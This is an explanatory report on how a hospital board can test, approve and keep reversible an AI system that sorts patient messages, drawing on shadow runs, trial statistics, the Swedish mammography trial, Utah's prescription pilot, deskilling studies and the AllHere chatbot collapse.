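How long a shadow run needs to last depends on how often the outcome occurs, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. The hospital would see about 800 urgent messages a month, which is plenty for an overall figure. But if 2% of its messages are in Spanish, it would see only about 16 urgent Spanish messages a month, and collecting 200 would take more than a year. The hospital could add old Spanish messages to the test instead of waiting. Clinicians also have to grade messages that the system marked as routine, or they will never find the urgent ones it missed. If they find an urgent message still waiting for an answer, they should act on it at once, even though this interferes with the test.

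A shadow run cannot show whether the system helps. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a run cannot directly establish savings in work or reporting time. A hospital in Zurich found that the gap between prediction and benefit can be large. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, built a model to predict which patients would miss appointments for a scan. On the usual scale, where 0.5 is no better than chance, it scored 0.65 on past appointments and 0.61 in a 13-month shadow run. The score fell partly because the mix of appointments had changed. For example, the model relied heavily on whether staff had left the reason for the appointment blank, and staff were doing this less often.

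The researchers then ran a nine-month trial in which a staff member phoned some of the high-risk patients to remind them. In the group to be called, 21.9% of patients missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% in the control group. The model did identify people who were more likely than average to miss a scan, but the calls made no difference overall. Patients who answered the phone missed fewer appointments than those who didn't (18.4% against 26.7%). A vendor could present this as a success, but people who answer a hospital's calls may be more likely to turn up anyway.

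### A limited trial with human checking

Some mistakes appear only when staff use a system under pressure. Borycki and colleagues note that conventional software tests often miss these errors because the urgency and complexity of real cases cause them. A nurse with 60 unread messages may skip everything the system has marked as routine, which no shadow run would reveal. The next stage therefore has to be live, but with few patients and close checking.

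Utah is running a pilot of this kind. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes an AI system from the company Doctronic that can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to Healthesystems, the pilot has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks the renewals before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, reviews are monthly until the pilot ends.

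The state's medical board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This is a good answer for the first 250 patients but a weaker one for the next 1,000, because a review after the patient has collected the drug may come too late to prevent harm.

The results from the first five months show why it matters who checks the system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*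 (Stevens, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state added outside evaluators and more pilots, in areas such as acne care.

The hospital's own nurses should check the system's grades during the trial. Ideally they would grade each message before seeing the system's grade, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen.

### What the trial is worth to the hospital

A tenth of messages for a quarter of a year is one fortieth of a full year's use. A sound system would therefore bring in about $25,000 during the trial, and an unsound one would cost about $100,000. At the board's starting probability of 0.60 that the system is sound, the trial costs $25,000 on average (0.6 × 25,000 − 0.4 × 100,000 = −25,000). This calculation leaves out the effect of the extra checking, which would probably reduce both the harm from an unsound system and the time saved by a sound one.

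Suppose 95% of sound systems and 20% of unsound ones would pass the trial. The chance of a pass is then 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65, and a pass raises the board's probability that the system is sound to 0.57 / 0.65, or 0.88. This is above the approval threshold of 0.80, so the board can approve. A fail lowers the probability to 0.09, so the board should refuse.

If the board approves the system for a full year only after a pass, that year is worth 0.57 × 1 − 0.08 × 4 = $0.25 million on average. The choices compare as follows:

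| What the board does | Average value, before set-up costs |
|---|---|
| Approves at once for a year | −$1.0 million |
| Refuses | 0 |
| Runs the trial, then approves for a year if the system passes | +$0.225 million |

The trial turns a proposal the board should reject into one worth pursuing, because it exposes the hospital to a small part of the possible loss and prevents most of the rest. But if the set-up costs of connecting the software and training the staff came to $250,000, the board should reject the proposal without a trial.

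The comparison slightly favors the trial because it counts 15 months instead of 12. If the board counted only one year in total, a system that passed would have nine months of full use left, and the trial would be worth about $0.16 million. A trial would then be the best choice for any starting probability between about 0.49 and 0.93. Below that range the board should refuse, and above it the delay costs more than the information is worth.

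The 20% figure, the share of unsound systems that would pass the trial, deserves the most scrutiny. Suppose a sound system misses 5% of urgent messages and an unsound one misses 15%. If the trial includes 240 urgent messages and allows up to 24 misses, only about 2% of unsound systems would pass by luck. The other 18% have faults that the trial would not reveal, perhaps because they affect only patients who did not write during those three months. A longer trial makes a lucky pass less likely but does not necessarily reveal these faults.

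### Widening the use, and the comparison with drug trials

Once the system passes, the board could move straight to full use, since the board's probability is above the threshold. But it would learn more by first extending the system to half the clinics, chosen at random, and comparing their waiting times with those in the other half. Without that comparison, the board might credit the system with an improvement that came from hiring two more nurses.

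Medicines go through similar stages. Phase 1 trials typically test safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people, and phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in 300 to 3,000 people, and monitoring continues after approval. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar sequence for AI that would help doctors choose heart drugs. The sequence starts with tests on past data and at other sites, followed by shadow running, an early study with clinicians, a randomised trial and continued monitoring.

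AI is easier to test than a drug in one way. A hospital can run software in the background for months, but nobody can test a drug on patients without giving it to them. In other ways AI is harder to test. A vendor can change its model after the trial. Drugs also work in roughly the same way in different hospitals, while the benefit of a message-sorting system depends on who reads the messages and how quickly, so the board can learn less from a trial elsewhere. A single software fault can affect every patient on the same morning, whereas a drug's side effects usually appear in one patient at a time. Finally, a company normally can't sell a new drug until regulators have accepted its trials, but for much hospital software only the buyer insists on each stage.

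### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose the system sorts 3,000 messages in the trial without a serious failure, such as telling a patient who is having a stroke to wait for a routine appointment. The board can then estimate an upper limit on the rate of such failures, but it can't conclude that they never happen. If there are no failures in *n* independent cases, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

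The "rule of three" follows from the chance of a clean record. If the system fails at a rate *r*, the chance of no failure in *n* cases is

*(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nr)*

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when *nr* is about 3, so it is below 5% for any rate above 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean cases, the board can rule out failure rates above about one in 1,000, but not a rate of one in 2,000. A system that fails at that rate would still get through the trial without a failure 22% of the time. With 120,000 messages a year, the hospital could expect it to produce about 60 serious failures in a year of full use. The board would need about 6,000 clean cases to rule out that rate.

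The evidence is often weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, only cases in which the failure could have happened count. The system can wrongly mark a message as routine only if the message is urgent, and the trial includes about 240 urgent messages. Even if the system caught them all, it might still miss as many as 1.25% of urgent messages (3/240), or 120 a year. Second, the cases have to be independent, so ten messages from one patient about the same headache are closer to one case than to ten.

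By the same arithmetic, if none of the first 250 patients in Utah had received a dangerous renewal, the rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The first phase can therefore reveal a system that often makes dangerous mistakes, but it could miss one that makes them once in every 200 patients. This is a good reason to keep some protection in later stages, such as having a nurse read every message the same day.

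### When to look at the results, and when to stop

A board will want to follow the trial as it runs, but frequent checks can mislead it. If a new arrangement is exactly as good as the old one, researchers who compare the two once, using the conventional test, have a 5% chance of finding a difference that is due only to luck. If they check repeatedly and stop as soon as they find a difference, that risk rises to 14% with five checks and 19% with ten, as the statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated in 1969.

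A vendor who suggests ending the trial early because "the results are already excellent" may be taking advantage of this, perhaps without realising it. The remedy is a stopping rule, in which the board decides in advance when it will look at the results and what result would end the trial. Researchers who plan five checks using Stuart Pocock's 1977 method stop only for a result that luck would produce about 1.6% of the time at any one check, which keeps the overall risk of mistaking luck for a real effect at 5%.

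A different rule makes sense for harm, since stopping a good system for a few weeks does much less damage than continuing with a dangerous one. But a rule that is too sensitive will end nearly every trial. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025) gives the example of an employer that tests software for screening job applicants and pauses it if the results for any group fall below a limit for two weeks in a row. At the hospital, if a sound system has a 5% chance of a bad week through luck, a rule that stops the trial after one bad week would stop it 49% of the time over 13 weeks. Requiring two bad weeks in a row would reduce that to about 3%.

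Under the two-week rule, patients face an unsound system for an extra week. The board can therefore use that rule for the share of missed messages and add a separate one that pauses the trial at once if a delayed answer seriously harms a patient. Someone other than the project's manager should have the power to apply both rules.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A large Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how these precautions work in practice, and it produced results that a layperson can use. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The trial tested an arrangement in which AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the AI's findings, but they decided which women to call back for more tests.

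The danger was that a single radiologist would miss cancers that a second would have caught. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the safety check that the researchers planned for when 80,000 women had joined the trial. Normal screening found about five cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could halt the trial if the AI group's rate had fallen to three. They chose 80,000 because fewer might not have been enough to rule out such a fall. Until then, they watched whether radiologists were calling back fewer women than usual, which could have been an early sign of missed cancers.

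The trial continued after the check, by which point radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of data from about 106,000 women. The final results came after the researchers followed the women for two years to count cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings.

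| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in the second could be. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new arrangement if it led to at most 20% more cancers between screenings. Allowing for chance, the true figure could lie between 35% fewer and 18% more, so the arrangement met that standard.

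A hospital director can understand this evidence without knowing how the AI works. The researchers assigned women to groups at random, so the groups were alike, and they counted cancers instead of agreement with an expert's labels. Charities and public bodies paid for the trial, not the vendor. The women could refuse to take part, though only 127 of the first 80,160 did. The board could offer the same choice to patients whose messages would be in its own trial.

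The evidence still applies mainly to the setup the researchers tested. Radiologists at one centre did all the reading, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. The hospital used one type of scanner and one version of the AI. At the safety check, the AI group also had more cancers at the earliest stage (60 against 38), some of which might never have caused harm. A clinic with less experienced staff could reasonably treat the trial as a reason to run its own, but not as proof that it would get the same result.

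Few hospital AI systems have been through anything similar. *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support* (Mustafa, Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of AI for hospital infections and found no randomised trials. Existing trials of clinical AI tend to favour it. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues), 70 of 86 trials reported a positive main result, but most took place at a single centre.

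### How a trial can mislead

The board's calculation assumes that the trial catches 80% of unsound systems. If it caught only 60%, a pass would raise the board's probability that the system is sound to 0.78 instead of 0.88, and the board should still refuse. Several common mistakes could lower the catch rate this way.

One mistake is to hold the trial in an easy place. *The Evidence Ladder* warns that pilots often begin in well-resourced settings, and that people then use the results to justify deployment in places with fewer staff and different patients. A hospital clinic that volunteers is likely to have an enthusiastic manager and enough nurses. The board should instead choose clinics at random and make sure they include one that is short of staff and one with many patients who write in Spanish.

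During a trial, staff may also be unusually careful because they know others are watching. A nurse might read every "routine" message closely, and the vendor might have an engineer on call. A year later, the nurse may have seen thousands of correct grades and started skimming, and the engineer may have moved on to another customer. Lång and colleagues similarly worry that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on AI once studies have shown it to be safe. The board can test for this by withdrawing the vendor's extra support for the last month of the trial. It can also compare how many of the system's mistakes the nurses catch in the first and third months.

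Some harms take longer to appear than any reasonable trial lasts. If the system marks a message about a painless lump as routine, the consequences may not be clear for a year or more. The Swedish researchers needed two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A board that cannot wait that long can look for an earlier sign, such as how long patients with symptoms of cancer wait for an appointment. It should also keep a list of the patients in the trial so that clinicians can check their records later.

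A change to the model can make the results out of date before the trial ends. If the vendor installs a new version after two months, about 2,000 of the trial messages will have tested a version the hospital no longer uses, and only 1,000 will have tested the new one. The vendor should keep the version fixed during the trial, except for urgent repairs. Afterwards, the hospital can retest new versions on the saved trial messages, as Lång and colleagues planned to do with their mammograms. The hospital can't learn from saved messages how staff will react to a new version, and the messages gradually become less like current ones. *Validation is not enough* points out that test conditions rarely last once a system is part of daily work.

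Finally, some trials that start with a tenth of messages slowly grow into full use without a vote, because nobody has set a date for a decision and the staff have got used to the system. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* finds that standards for how often to review a system, and what result should lead to action, are still incomplete. Utah avoided part of this problem by limiting the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) to 12 months. The hospital board can likewise approve the trial only until a set date, after which the system goes back to shadow running unless the board has seen the results and voted to continue.

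## Keeping an approval reversible

A system that passes every stage of a trial may still be unsound. The board can set a lower threshold for approval only if the hospital has a workable way to remove the system and would notice a failure and act on it.

### Why it pays to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as felling an ancient forest. They showed that comparing average gains and losses makes such decisions look too attractive if better information may arrive later, because someone who has already acted can no longer use it. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value. It exists even for people who care only about the average result, not the risk.

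Suppose new evidence has raised the hospital board's probability that the message-sorting system is sound to 0.85. Approving it for a year is then worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = $0.25 million, so approval is better than refusal. But an independent study due in three months will settle whether the system is sound. If the board waits, it will approve the system only if it is sound and then collect nine months of gains. Waiting is therefore worth 0.85 × 0.75, or about $0.64 million, so the board should wait if it could not reverse an approval.

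Now suppose the hospital could remove an unsound system as soon as the study appeared, a quarter of the way through the year, and so take only a quarter of the loss. Approving at once would then be worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1 = $0.70 million, slightly more than waiting.

But if the faults would show up only when the hospital used the system on its own messages, the board would learn nothing by waiting three months, and the hospital could lose $250,000 in gains. And if the board is already confident enough, which in this example means the probability is above 0.94, even an irreversible approval is better than waiting for the study.

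Refusing approval can also have permanent effects. A patient whose message about a stroke sits unread in the hospital's current queue may never recover, so the board should not always choose the option that looks easiest to reverse.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Withdrawing an approval tends to get harder with time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and costly. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

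In the system's first month, the nurses who used to sort messages still work at the hospital, but nobody knows how well the system will work during a flu season. Two years later the hospital has plenty of evidence, but it may have moved those nurses to other jobs and planned its staffing around the system's grades. Suppose the system costs the hospital $300,000 a year more than it is worth. The hospital would recover a removal cost of $100,000 in four months, but recovering $900,000 would take three years, and the directors might reasonably keep the system even if they wouldn't buy it again.

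Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem and recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. The dilemma is less severe for harms that a board can foresee. For example, a board can know before using the system that a vendor might leak patients' messages, so it can deal with that risk in the first contract.

### What an exit is worth to the hospital

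The board's original threshold of 0.80 is based on an unsound system running for a full year and costing $4 million. If the hospital always catches a failing system early and removes it, the loss falls to $1 million and the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. Approval at the board's starting probability of 0.60 is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = $0.2 million, so the board can approve without any new evidence.

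If the hospital notices only half of such failures, the average loss is 0.5 × $1 million + 0.5 × $4 million = $2.5 million. The threshold is then 2.5 / 3.5, or about 0.71, and the board cannot approve.

| Share of unsound systems that the hospital catches early | Average loss from an unsound system | Approval threshold | Value of approving at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.0 million | 0.50 | +$0.2 million |
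| 83% (five in six) | $1.5 million | 0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | $1.75 million | 0.64 | −$0.1 million |
| 50% | $2.5 million | 0.71 | −$0.4 million |
| 0% | $4.0 million | 0.80 | −$1.0 million |

At 0.60, the board must therefore expect the hospital to catch more than five in six unsound systems. The right to cancel the contract at any time doesn't help with failures that nobody notices.

Keeping the ability to leave also costs money. Even if the hospital caught every failure, it could spend at most $200,000 a year on monitoring and on keeping the old arrangement ready before refusal became the better choice. A large cancellation fee could also make refusal the better choice. If leaving early cost $600,000, the loss from an unsound system would rise to $1.6 million and the threshold to 0.62, just above the board's 0.60.

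### What stopping the system cannot undo

The hospital can switch off software in minutes, but some of its effects will remain.

| Harm | What remains after the system stops | What the approver can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Permanent damage from a delayed reply | Have a nurse read every message the same day |
| Leaked data | Copies that other people have made | Give the vendor less data and limit how long it can keep it |
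| Published model weights | Copies that anyone can run or alter | Finish the safety tests before publication |
| Lost skill | Staff who no longer do the job as well without the system | Keep staff in practice |

Model weights are the numbers that determine how an AI model responds. A company can withdraw a model it offers only as an online service, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies. Its directors should therefore treat publication as irreversible when they decide whether to approve it. A hospital could face the same problem if a vendor wanted to train a model on patients' messages and then publish it.

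The loss should include any harm that removing the system cannot undo, however good the exit plan is. If an unsound system also leaked records and caused a further $2 million of harm before anyone noticed, removing it early would leave a loss of $3 million instead of $1 million, and the threshold would rise from 0.50 to 0.75.

### Whether staff lose the skill to work without AI

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during examinations. The centres used the tool only on certain days. In the three months before its introduction, 19 experienced doctors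 found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

It is less clear that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and thought they might instead have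 changed their habits.

Two results support this caution. Detection fell furthest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection with AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. Busier clinics could have lowered detection both with and without AI, and so could doctors relying too much on the AI.

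In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it altogether (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
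|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

With adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. The Norwegian trial could have missed a small lasting effect, partly because some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

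The longer staff use a system, the more skill they may lose. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system, not an AI one, for more than a decade. By the time their firm lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. New staff may never learn the skill. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers completed a coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those prompted to use an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others.

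The colonoscopy studies suggest that the hospital's nurses might sort messages less well during a brief outage but recover if the system were withdrawn permanently. The accountants' experience is a reason not to count on that recovery if the withdrawal comes after ten years, because many of the nurses might by then never have sorted messages themselves.

### Why organisations keep systems that have failed

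The people who approved a system may be reluctant to give it up even when the evidence of failure is clear. The psychologist Barry Staw tested this in 1976 with 240 business students who played executives at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while for others someone else had made that choice. The students then learned how the chosen division had done and divided another $20 million between the two. Students gave that division about $13 million if they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. They gave it about $8 million to $9 million if it had done well or someone else had chosen it.

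Staw called this escalating commitment, and later results have been mixed. In 1993 Scott Armstrong and two colleagues found little sign of it in experiments on marketing decisions. A 2012 review by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, which pooled many studies, found that responsibility for the first decision tended to increase commitment. In 2009 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggested instead that people usually preferred the option they chose from the start, and may keep investing because they still think it is better, not because they want to justify themselves.

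Either explanation is a reason to let someone else judge whether the system is failing. Evidence from real organisations supports this. Staw and two colleagues studied 132 Californian banks over nine years and reported in 1997 that the banks wrote off more bad loans after senior executives had left. This may be partly because new executives like to blame losses on their predecessors, so a new reviewer could also be too eager to remove a system that works.

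Doctors can continue a practice for years after it has been disproven. In 2001 a trial found that keeping intensive care patients' blood sugar within a narrow, low range saved lives, and American hospitals slowly adopted the practice. A much larger trial in 2009 found the opposite. In that trial, 27.5% of patients under tight blood sugar control died, compared with 24.9% of the others. Daniel Niven and colleagues reported in 2015 that the American units they studied had barely reduced their use of tight control by the end of 2012.

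Doctors do sometimes change course quickly. In 2002, a large trial reported that a common hormone treatment for menopause carried serious risks, and by the following year American prescriptions for such treatments had fallen by more than a third. The news was on front pages, and patients could stop the treatment themselves. But few patients would know that software had sorted their messages, so a hospital cannot rely on them to demand its removal.

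### The collapse of AllHere

A vendor can also fail after approval, even if its product works. In 2023 the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the United States, hired the start-up AllHere to build a chatbot called Ed for students and their families. According to LA School Report, the two-year contract was worth $6.2 million and included three one-year renewal options.

The district launched Ed in March 2024 and dropped AllHere about three months later, after paying it $3 million (Fortune, 2026). By then AllHere had furloughed nearly all its employees, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026). It filed for bankruptcy that September.

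In November 2024 prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. They allege in *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that the founder told investors the company's 2020 revenue was about $3.7 million, when it was about $11,000, and named school systems as customers that had no contract with AllHere. The founder pleaded not guilty, and the court file showed no activity between late September 2025 and March 2026 (Keierleber and Moore, 2026, *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*). A school board worried about a small vendor could check the same kinds of claim by asking for audited accounts and phoning the customers the vendor names.

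The district could leave easily, mainly because almost nobody depended on Ed. It had announced a pilot for 55,000 students in 101 schools, but officials later said the pilot involved a sample of students and parents at a small number of schools. The district had also paid only about half of the contract's value. Government Technology reported that Miami-Dade's schools paid AllHere about $1.6 million for a different service before the company collapsed. The schools later moved to ban AllHere from bidding for three years, but a ban has little effect on a bankrupt company.

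The students' data was harder to deal with. A former AllHere manager said the company had not protected it properly. The superintendent told the Los Angeles Times (2024) in July that this, if true, would have violated the contract. That might have helped the district in a claim against a solvent company, but an indemnity or any other promise is worth little once a vendor cannot pay. In February 2026, ArcaMax carried a report that there was no evidence of a related breach affecting students or employees.

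The district was slow to explain what had gone wrong. The superintendent promised a task force and expected it to finish in about three months, but Keierleber and Moore found no published results 19 months later. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that in November 2024 the district still hoped to salvage the chatbot. This could be escalating commitment, or the district may sensibly have wanted to reuse software it had paid for.

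In February 2026 the FBI searched the superintendent's home and office, reportedly in connection with the AllHere contract. He denied wrongdoing and resigned in June. Peetz Stephens and colleagues reported that month that he had not been charged with any crime. In September the district blocked all generative AI tools on students' devices (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board and parents*). The block may have had little to do with AllHere, since the school board had voted in April to limit screen time after parents complained.

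### What makes withdrawal possible in practice

The hospital board can put the terms of withdrawal into the same resolution that approves the message-sorting system. It might include the following:

| What the hospital needs | Example |
|---|---|
| A written trigger | Each month clinicians regrade 500 messages that the system marked as routine. If six or more were urgent, the hospital pauses the system. |
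| A person with the power to stop it | The senior nurse on duty can pause the system at any hour without asking anyone. |
| A working fallback | Nurses can return to sorting every message themselves within two hours. |
| The return of data | The vendor sends the hospital a usable copy of its data every month, and deletes its own copies within 30 days of the contract's end. |
| An end date | The approval ends after 12 months unless the board votes to renew it. |

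The board can estimate how well the trigger would work. In the trial example, 800 of the 10,000 messages each month were urgent, and a sound system missed 5% of them while an unsound one missed 15%. If the system also wrongly flags 20% of routine messages as urgent, a sample of 500 messages it did not flag should contain about three missed urgent messages if the system is sound and about eight if it is not. The first month's sample would contain six or more for about 81% of such unsound systems, just short of the five in six that the board needs at 0.60. Over two months, the trigger would catch more than 96% of them, but the extra month allows more harm.

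The same trigger would pause about 6% of sound systems in any month by chance, so a pause should lead to a larger sample within a few days rather than immediate cancellation. Regrading 500 messages a month at a minute each takes a little over eight hours, a small effort compared with the loss it could prevent. Clinicians should sample Spanish messages separately.

Staw's experiments are another reason not to give the manager who championed the system the power to stop it. Whoever has that power needs a deputy for nights and weekends, and protection from blame if a pause proves unnecessary. A nurse who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will wait for more evidence before pausing the system, and patients will go without replies in the meantime.

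An untested fallback may fail when the hospital needs it. The hospital can test it by switching the system off for one unannounced day a month and measuring how long urgent messages wait. This also keeps the nurses in practice and would show whether they are losing the skill. If waiting times on those days get longer over the year, the hospital needs more practice days or more staff before it can rely on being able to stop using the system. The hospital needs a fallback even if the system is sound, because a bankrupt vendor may switch the system off without warning.

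Monthly copies of the data are safer than a promise to return everything at the end, when the vendor may have no staff left to do it. The copies should include the system's grades and any corrections by nurses, so that the hospital can investigate past mistakes and test a replacement. Deletion is harder to check. If the vendor has trained a model on the messages, deleting the files will not remove what the model learned from them, so the board should decide at the start whether to allow that training.

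Full approval needs an end date, just as a trial does, so that the system's supporters have to make the case for it again. Otherwise the system stays until someone argues for removing it, and that person may have to tell colleagues that approving it was a mistake. The board should vote on renewal before the deadline for cancelling the contract, or the hospital may already be committed to another year's fees.

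Renewals can become a formality too. In 1976 Colorado passed a law that closed state agencies unless legislators renewed them, and about three dozen states adopted similar laws. Roughly a third of those states later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and rarely led to an important agency closing. The board can keep its own review short by asking a director who took no part in the original approval to report on the monthly samples, the practice days and the vendor's accounts. The directors can then decide whether they would buy the system today.
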